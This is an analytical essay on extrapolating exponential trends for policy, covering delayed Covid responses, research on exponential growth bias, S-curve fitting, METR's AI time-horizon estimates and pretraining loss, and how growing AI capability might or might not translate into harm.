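The formula describes how a quantity grows. It gives the harm added by a delay only if harm rises in proportion to that quantity, and if the eventual response stops the growth but cannot lower the level already reached. The argument against waiting for visible damage also holds only if the lag is long compared with the doubling time.

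Deaths are roughly proportional to infections as long as hospitals can treat everyone. Once hospitals are full, deaths rise faster than infections, and a delay does more harm than the formula implies. It does less if every doubling adds the same amount of harm, because a delay of six doublings then adds only six units of harm while the quantity grows 64-fold. There may also be a threshold below which the quantity hurts nobody. Waiting does no harm until the quantity reaches that threshold, so a government needs to know the threshold at least as much as the doubling time.

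Epidemics can be reversed, but slowly. Arnold and colleagues estimated that cases in England fell by only 4% a day under lockdown. At that rate, undoing one day of the earlier growth takes almost five days, and undoing a week takes about 33. This explains why starting the measures a week earlier shortened the full lockdown by 34 days in their model. Both calculations use the same growth rates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

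If a maker can recall a dangerous product, a delay does damage only until the recall. Suppose that 1,000 units are in use, that the number doubles every month, and that each month one unit in a hundred injures somebody. After six months there are 64,000 units, and they have caused about 630 injuries. If the maker then recalls them all, the injuries stop. If it can only stop selling them, the units already sold go on causing 640 injuries a month, more than in the first six months combined.

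AI models can resemble either case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall every copy. The delay formula fits published weights badly because the irreversible step happens on a single day. A rule against publication can't keep that model private whether it arrives a week late or two years late, though it can still apply to the next model.

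When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, present damage is a fairly good guide to present danger. If AI capabilities double every 131 days and criminals begin to misuse a new ability within a month, capabilities will have grown by only about 17% before the damage appears. In the Covid example, a three-week lag hid a 128-fold rise. When harm from AI appears quickly, the case for early action rests mainly on how long governments take to respond, and the case is stronger for harms that stay hidden for years.

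### Two years of lawmaking

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, has doubled every four to seven months. The doubling time was about 196 days over 2019–2025 and has been about 131 days since 2023. The table applies both rates to the time a government might need to pass a law and bring it into force.

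| Time to respond | Growth at 196 days per doubling | Growth at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 year | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2 years | 13-fold | 48-fold |
| 3 years | 48-fold | 330-fold |

Measured in doublings, a law that takes two years at the faster rate is about as slow as England's lockdown was. The time horizon would double 5.6 times in those two years, and infections that double every three days would double six times in the 18 days between England's first death and its lockdown. This is the best version of the pandemic comparison because it doesn't require AI to move as fast as a virus, only governments to be slow relative to what they are trying to control.

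But the table shows growth in a measure of capability, not in harm. If AI systems could complete one-hour tasks when work on a law began, they would manage tasks of 13 or 48 hours by the time it took effect. The time horizon does not measure thefts, injuries or lost jobs, which might rise 48-fold, slightly or not at all. Growth in infections is easier to translate into harm, because an infected person has a measurable chance of dying.

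The table shows that a law written around the abilities of today's models may be out of date by the time it takes effect. That is a good reason to begin the slow parts of regulation early, such as hiring technical staff and giving a regulator legal powers, and to let the regulator update the details later. It is a weaker reason to impose any particular restriction now.

The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, modelled what happens when AI does an increasing share of AI research while the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed. In 49% of his simulations, progress kept accelerating, which would shorten the doubling time. In most of the others, diminishing returns eventually slowed progress. Growth over two years could therefore be considerably higher or lower than the table shows.

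### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a growing index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The correct answer for this series is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

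*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) described the pattern behind these answers. People correctly multiply by a constant factor at each step, but the factor they use is much too small. Most use only about a fifth of the exponent when they see numbers, and about 4% when they see a graph. In the series above, the correct factor is 2.72 a year. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would multiply by 1.22 instead and predict about 400. With a graph, the prediction would be about 180, hardly more than the last value shown.

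Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but other researchers have found the same error with different tasks, so the general finding does not depend on them. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, so the error does not reflect a general difficulty with forecasting.

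Extra data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. When the points covered the same five years, students who saw seven points made predictions about a third as high as those who saw three. With more points, the steps between them are smaller and the growth looks gentler. If the same holds outside the laboratory, people who follow an epidemic through daily figures may find it less alarming than those who check once a week.

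Inverting the series did improve predictions. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht numbers that shrank exponentially, the equivalent of reporting land per person instead of population. The best quarter of the predictions were correct, and the typical student now accounted for more than half of the exponent.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report three experiments they ran in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In the first, participants guessed the number of American coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated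 it more than liberals did.

In the second experiment, half of the participants read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others did.

In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. Five doublings give a 32-fold rise. Some participants first had to estimate four intermediate values, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered directly. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. The statistical evidence for the effects on support is only moderate (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024), and attitudes in an online survey may not carry over to behaviour. Still,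 the result is encouraging because most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the danger was personal.

How the growth is stated matters too. In the experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants predicted how many infections there would be after 30 days, starting from about 1,000. Some saw the growth as a daily percentage and others as a doubling time. They also estimated how many infections a country would avoid by slowing the growth. Each question received 102 to 116 answers.

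| Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share showing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, given as 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Slow growth, given as doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Fast growth, given as 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Fast growth, given as doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Infections avoided, from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
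| Infections avoided, from doubling every 3 days to every 8 | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

People answered every question better when they were given doubling times. Kucharski also recommends counting the doublings themselves. If cases have risen from 500 to 1,000 in a week, they are three doublings away from 8,000, distant as that number sounds, and will reach it in three weeks if the trend continues.

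Participants in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gave their worst answers when asked about the benefit of slowing the growth, which is the question a government faces when it considers acting early. Difficulty with forecasting growth does not fully explain this error. The number of infections avoided should equal the difference between a person's forecasts for fast and slow growth, but about two-thirds of participants who saw growth rates, and three-quarters of those who saw doubling times, gave a smaller number.

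Logarithmic graphs, which give every tenfold increase the same height, also improve predictions. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the pandemic, when exponential growth was widely discussed. They still badly underestimated it on ordinary graphs, especially those showing a more advanced epidemic.

### Whether the bias explains official delay

Ministers are probably prone to these errors too, because education gives limited protection and experience doesn't reliably correct them. The participants in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, but made the errors anyway. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar rewarded people for accurate forecasts of Covid-19 and found more bias in countries where the epidemic was further along.

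Their scientific advisers, however, were calculating, while most of the experiments asked for quick, intuitive guesses (Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds per problem). The main numerical error in Britain was in the inputs to the calculation, which even a perfect intuition for exponential growth would not have corrected. SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, believed that cases were doubling every five to six days and that Britain was two to four weeks behind Italy. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* reports that the available estimates came mostly from Chinese data and varied widely, and that those from the best-established research groups and leading journals dominated the discussion. On 20 March, three days before the lockdown, two teams showed the government's modelling group that British cases were doubling about every three days, so growth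 that the advisers expected to take four weeks would take about two.

Better use of the data might have given earlier warning. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* argues that Chinese figures allowed a good estimate of the doubling time by 4 February, more than a month before Italy's lockdown. But the estimate relies on counting from the day a country reaches 100 cases, and researchers learned how well this worked only after the epidemic had spread elsewhere.

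The bias is a more plausible explanation for the ministers' delay, but only a partial one. They already had the official worst-case projection in February, so they did not need to work out for themselves where the growth could lead. False reassurance from inside government also held them back. They may also have underestimated how much an early measure would prevent, as most people in the experiments did, but no experiment has tested ministers.

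The bias explains even less in the case of AI legislation, because drafting, consultation and votes take time however well legislators understand exponential growth. The bias is also no evidence that a trend will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the growth would go on "uninhibited", so a low answer was wrong. Nobody can promise that AI progress will continue that way, and a person who predicts slower progress may understand exponential growth well but expect it to end in this case.

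## How far a growth trend can be extrapolated

Growth in a finite world eventually ends. Policymakers need to know whether it will end before the quantity reaches a dangerous level, but the data collected so far often fit either outcome.

### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

An exponential curve has the formula N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and ln 2/r is the doubling time. A logistic curve, or S-curve, has the formula

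N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t\*)))

Here K is the ceiling and t\* is the time of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before t\*, the curve is almost identical to the exponential Ke^(r(t − t\*)). It falls short of that exponential by the fraction N/K, the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, and at the inflection point it is 50%.

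The table compares an exponential with two S-curves that start out the same way.

| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 985 | 39,590 |

After six doublings, the two S-curves are only 6% apart, although their ceilings are 1,000 and 100,000. To estimate a ceiling, a forecaster has to measure how far the curve has fallen below its initial exponential trend. When the lower curve reaches 60, this shortfall is 6%, and dividing 60 by 6% gives the correct ceiling of 1,000. If errors in the data make the shortfall look like 1% or 11%, the estimate becomes 6,000 or about 550. In practice the estimate is even less reliable, because the forecaster also has to estimate the exponential trend.

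The percentage growth rate of a logistic S-curve is r(1 − N/K), where N is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when N is close to zero. The rate falls from the beginning, so the doubling time gets longer. This lengthening is the earliest sign of a ceiling and can appear well before the inflection point, but a temporary slowdown looks the same at first.

### How errors grow with distance

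Epidemics are a good test, because epidemiologists understand why they level off. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model with lockdown measures to Spain's Covid-19 epidemic. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the measures were strong enough to produce one. Their forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths spread apart extremely fast. Better data would not have solved the problem, since it persisted when they used error-free artificial data.

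Some researchers conclude that forecasters should give probabilities for different outcomes of an epidemic instead of a date for its peak. Uncertainty about that date need not prevent early action. In March 2020, a minister who didn't know when cases would peak could still see that another week of growth would mean almost four times as many.

Technologies change more slowly, and forecasts for them stay useful for longer. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend: each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have standard deviation s, and a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

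s²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which makes the forecast more wrong every year. With seven years of data, the typical error is 3.5 times as large seven years ahead as one year ahead. These errors are in the logarithm of the quantity being forecast, so if forecasts for next year are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, forecasts for seven years ahead are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5^3.5, or about four.

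Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from the early part of each record and comparing them with what came later. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors were about as large as the theory predicted. This supports extrapolating technological trends, as long as the forecast has a wide enough range. But they left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement, and their method assumes that the underlying trend continues, so it cannot give the probability that a trend will stop.

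### How METR calculates the time horizon

For AI, the trend that people extrapolate most is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a later METR analysis of its statistical assumptions explain the calculation:

1. METR has a collection of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.
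2. Each AI attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each AI, METR fits the formula p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. METR plots the logarithm of h against the date on which each leading model came out, and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a graph means exponential growth.

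The S-shaped formula in step 3 describes how success depends on task length. It does not imply that the horizon itself follows an S-curve over time.

For an AI with h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only about 1.2 hours. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

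A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. The human times are closer to a newly hired contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

The estimates in the first five rows of the table below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last row comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

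| AI model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The newest estimates are the least certain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7. Counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success also lowered it, to 9 hours, because occasional failures on these easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks.

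These errors matter less for the long-term trend. From GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 10.5 times in almost four years, or once every 4.5 months. If the last estimate were twice the true value, the horizon would have doubled once every 4.9 months. The same error would greatly affect any conclusion about the latest few months, so Lee leaves open whether the recent acceleration is real.

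Evidence for an earlier acceleration is stronger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, and that an index combining many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. A single S-curve cannot produce this kind of acceleration, because its percentage growth rate always falls.

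### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged METR's interpretation of its data. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in the early data lead to very different predicted ceilings. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They called a plateau plausible but accepted that continued exponential growth was too.

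Ge and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error on GPT-4 counts as much as a 10% error on GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. GPT-5's horizon of three hours is 45 times GPT-4's four minutes, so a 10% error on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much. The models from 2019 to 2023 then have almost no influence, and the shape of the curve depends on a few models released within about a year. Over such a short period, a steady exponential, a straight line and the middle of an S-curve are hard to tell apart.

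The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had not chosen its curve to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The fitting method can greatly affect the error. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case and so should do at least as well on the same test, but its error was 2,875 because they had fitted it by yet another method.

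METR's estimates soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve, which is twice the curve's level at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5, the ceiling was below about 4.6 hours on METR's original tasks, or about six hours on the newer ones. METR had already put GPT-5.2 at roughly six hours a few days before the date on the paper. It later estimated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

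METR's original trend was also too low. With time horizons doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, the trend would have reached about six hours by March 2026, when METR tested Mythos and measured a longer horizon. That result is evidence against an imminent plateau, but one value above the trend line does not establish that exponential growth will continue, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling would also fit.

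Ge and colleagues make a better argument with their second model, which treats an AI's capability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. In between, new components keep the product rising while older ones flatten. Past growth could therefore look exponential because one breakthrough followed another, and growth would stop if there were no new breakthroughs.

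In this model, the base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to follow in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's published series stops before the two forecasts separate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, and The Decoder reports that METR gives no precise estimates above that level. A better AI would still get a higher score, but the score would be a poor measure of how much better it was.

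### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

Readers may take the straight line on METR's graph to mean that every doubling is the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and compared this with how long it took a human. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time, while Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between the two to be curved.

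Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, while at other lengths it rose roughly as METR had assumed. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The bent curve predicted unseen results better than the straight one, particularly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 period.

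Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the published estimates. They also scored each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of steadily rising ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The link between task length and difficulty matters more for projections than for the past, because none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty increases beyond that. If month-long projects are much harder for AI than day-long ones, the horizon (the length of task AI can complete) could grow more slowly even while ability keeps rising at the same rate. If they are only slightly harder, the horizon could jump from days to months without any new breakthrough. Extending the trend to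 month-long tasks therefore assumes both that ability keeps rising and that longer tasks get harder at the same rate as before.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed within OpenAI, at 80% reliability, grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short period, but the finding fits METR's own warning about messier tasks. It is a reason to use the trend as evidence about well-defined software problems and to apply it less confidently to research or office work.

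### A plateau that ended

Pretraining loss is another measure of AI progress, and it does not depend on a collection of tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. OpenAI proposed using this measure to set shared limits on AI development.

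GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%, began solving important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so a smooth loss curve gives little guidance about what the next improvement will make possible.

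In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the slow decline therefore came from the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, after which the loss stayed nearly flat for a long time.

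Ge and colleagues were thus probably right that base models had stopped improving much, at least at OpenAI. But anyone who fitted a curve to the loss at the end of 2025 would have concluded that pretraining was close to its limit, and within months the loss was falling faster than before.

The new rate may not last either. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI automating the work. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used a backlog of improvements all at once. If that is correct, the recent rate reflects a company catching up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. OpenAI expects further new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take less than five months at the recent rate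 and almost three years at the earlier one.

The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the figures, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also does not know the lowest possible loss for its data. The curve must flatten as it nears that floor, even if small reductions in loss have come to represent large improvements in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. He notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This explains how the time horizon could rise from minutes to hours while OpenAI's loss hardly changed.

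### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

When nobody understands a process well enough to say when it will end, a forecaster still needs a default estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, written partly in reply to Ge and colleagues, Scott Alexander proposes "Lindy's Law", the rule that a process we know nothing else about will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He compares this to walking past a geyser. If a visitor reads that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because visitors would hardly ever arrive so close to the end of so long an interval.

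Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two. This follows if the probability that the trend lasts longer than t years in total is 7/t. The chance that it lasts longer than nine years is then 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts longer than fourteen years is one half, so its median remaining life is seven years.

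He also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is a different assumption. With a tail of 7/t, the average is infinite because a few extremely long-lasting trends dominate it. A distribution of the same family has a mean remaining life of seven years only if its tail is (7/t)², which makes the trend much more likely to end soon.

| Ends within | Median of seven more years | Mean of seven more years |
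|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 23% |
| 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| 5 years | 42% | 66% |
| 7 years | 50% | 75% |

The result depends on the assumed distribution. If the trend had the same chance of ending each year and lasted seven more years on average, it would have a 25% chance of ending within two years.

The starting date matters at least as much. Alexander says a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. Epoch AI dates the last such change in the time horizon to October 2024, about two years ago, so the rule gives an even chance of another change within the next two years. The rule doesn't indicate the direction of that change, which could be a further acceleration. The geyser argument also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people start paying attention to a technology when it is growing fast.

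Despite these problems, Alexander's main point holds. All exponential growth ends, but that is no reason to think this trend will end now. Even the less favourable version of his rule gives the trend a 60% chance of lasting another two years, so a government that took seriously the possibility of it ending would still have to prepare for it to continue.

### Forecasts of solar power and Ebola

Alexander supports his case with forecasts that wrongly expected a trend to flatten. The best known are for solar power. He attributes them to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. Year after year, its main scenarios projected that growth in new installations would level off, but installations kept rising. In 2009 the agency expected world solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, but capacity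 passed that figure in 2016. Alexander's other example is the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that birth rates would soon stabilize in countries where they kept falling.

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention overestimated how far Ebola would spread in Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer et al., 2014) projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by the end of that month and 550,000 by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. Reaching 550,000 would have required about six more doublings in 16 weeks. By late January the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, so the projection for reported cases was about 29 times too high.

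In its projection, the CDC assumed no further measures and no change in people's behaviour. It calculated in the same report that the epidemic would decline if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were less likely to infect anyone. Governments and aid organisations then sent money, staff and thousands of beds, so the response accounts for part of the gap between projected and actual cases.

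*Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski et al., 2015) estimated that additional treatment beds had prevented about 56,600 cases there by early February 2015, including unreported ones, with a range of 48,300 to 84,500. This is about 4% of the gap between the 1.4 million cases the CDC projected for Liberia and Sierra Leone and the actual total, adjusted in the same way for unreported cases. If beds had prevented equally many cases in Liberia, the share would be about 8%. They probably prevented fewer, since nine of the eleven treatment units the American military built there had never had an Ebola patient, according to a 2015 New York Times report.

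The rest of the gap came from safer burials, contact tracing, people avoiding infection on their own initiative, and a projection that may have been too steep. Nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed. The estimate for beds also depends on how fast the epidemic would have grown without them, and Kucharski and colleagues assumed much slower growth than the CDC did. Foreign-funded beds probably explain a small part of the gap, and the wider response, including what West Africans did themselves, probably explains a larger part of unknown size.

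The solar scenarios were conditional too, because they assumed that governments would keep to their announced policies. In both cases forecasters held human behaviour constant, but it changed, in opposite directions, because people try to stop an epidemic and to expand a profitable technology. AI resembles solar power more than Ebola in this respect, since companies are spending heavily to keep the trend going. They will probably continue until the money runs out, the returns disappoint or governments stop them.

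These examples cannot show how often extrapolation succeeds. Alexander chose forecasts that had wrongly predicted a slowdown, and critics of the CDC remember a forecast that failed to predict one that happened. Farmer and Lafond provide better evidence because they tested the same method on many technologies, without choosing them for how the forecasts turned out.

### When knowledge of the process helps

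Alexander agrees with Ge and colleagues more than their dispute suggests. He says the best way to predict a process is to understand it, and he recommends his rule only where nobody does. Ge and colleagues write that only domain knowledge can show whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

Knowledge of the process is most useful when it supplies a ceiling that the data do not yet show. In a simple epidemic model, growth stops when a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, where R is the reproduction number. Knock and colleagues estimated R at 2.8 for England, which puts this share at 64%. An epidemiologist can calculate it from the first few weeks of an outbreak, when a curve fitted to the cases would give no usable ceiling. But the calculation assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. In Britain people did change it, and infections peaked long before most of the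 population had caught the virus.

Engineers sometimes have a similar advantage. The airspeed record rose through several types of engine, each of which improved until it reached its physical limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander argues that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor. Predicting the end of the trend would have required both to be right, because new types of engine had overcome the limits of old ones several times before. The argument is also easier to make now than when the record was still rising.

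For AI, the inputs are easier to forecast than the results. Data centres take years to build, and their cost and power use are known in advance, so analysts can roughly estimate how much computing power companies will have in two or three years. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these inputs think scaling could continue at its present rate for another few years. It is far less certain how much this computing power will improve AI's abilities. Tadepalli's model of automated AI research is detailed, but its simulations split almost evenly between continued acceleration and other outcomes because the most important parameters are unknown.

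A detailed model predicts growth better than a fitted curve only if someone can measure what limits the growth. If no one can, the recent trend, with a wide margin of error, is the better guide to the next one or two doublings, and no method can precisely forecast the tenth.

The loss figures also suggest that some people can forecast better than others. At the end of 2025, an outsider would have seen a plateau in OpenAI's pretraining, while people at the company knew about the research and computing power that were about to end it. In March 2026, according to gw, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model as the result of two years of research. A government that relied on published results would have learned of the change only after it had happened.

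## Whether growing capability means growing harm

Epidemiologists can turn a forecast of infections into a forecast of deaths because they know roughly what share of infected people die. Nobody knows a similar rate for AI, so a forecast of longer time horizons does not show how many frauds, accidents or lost jobs to expect.

### The links between an ability and its damage

A new ability does little damage while it stays inside the company that built it. The company first has to release the system, or someone has to steal it. People then have to use it, and some of them have to use it for an attack or trust it with something it gets wrong. The attack or mistake also has to get past any defences. The damage in a year is roughly

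users × harmful acts per user × share of acts that get past defences × damage per successful act

Suppose 10 million people use a system and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, are fraudsters. Each attempts 1,000 frauds a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2,000, so victims lose $2 million a year. If a better model doubles both the number of users and the number of frauds each fraudster attempts, losses rise to $8 million. But if banks use the same model to block three-quarters of the frauds that would have succeeded, losses stay at $2 million.

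| Link | How greater capability can add to harm | What can hold the harm back |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A stronger product is worth more to the company selling it | The company can restrict access |
| Adoption | More people find the system useful and give it more authority | Habits, budgets, laws and unreliable results |
| Misuse | Attackers need less skill and can make more attempts | Few people want to do serious harm |
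| Error | People trust the system with more important work | A better system makes fewer mistakes |
| Defence | Attacks become harder to recognise | Defenders can use the same AI |

Misuse can grow faster than capability, while errors may become rarer as systems improve. Most of the argument about AI has been over adoption, and past technologies provide some evidence about it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects

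The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: invention of AI methods, development of products that use them, adoption by particular people or firms, and diffusion through society. In their view, benefits and risks both arise mainly when people use AI, so faster invention does not by itself bring either closer.

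Electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying an existing building until they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop, while the program AlphaZero learned games such as chess within hours by playing against itself, where its mistakes could not hurt anyone.

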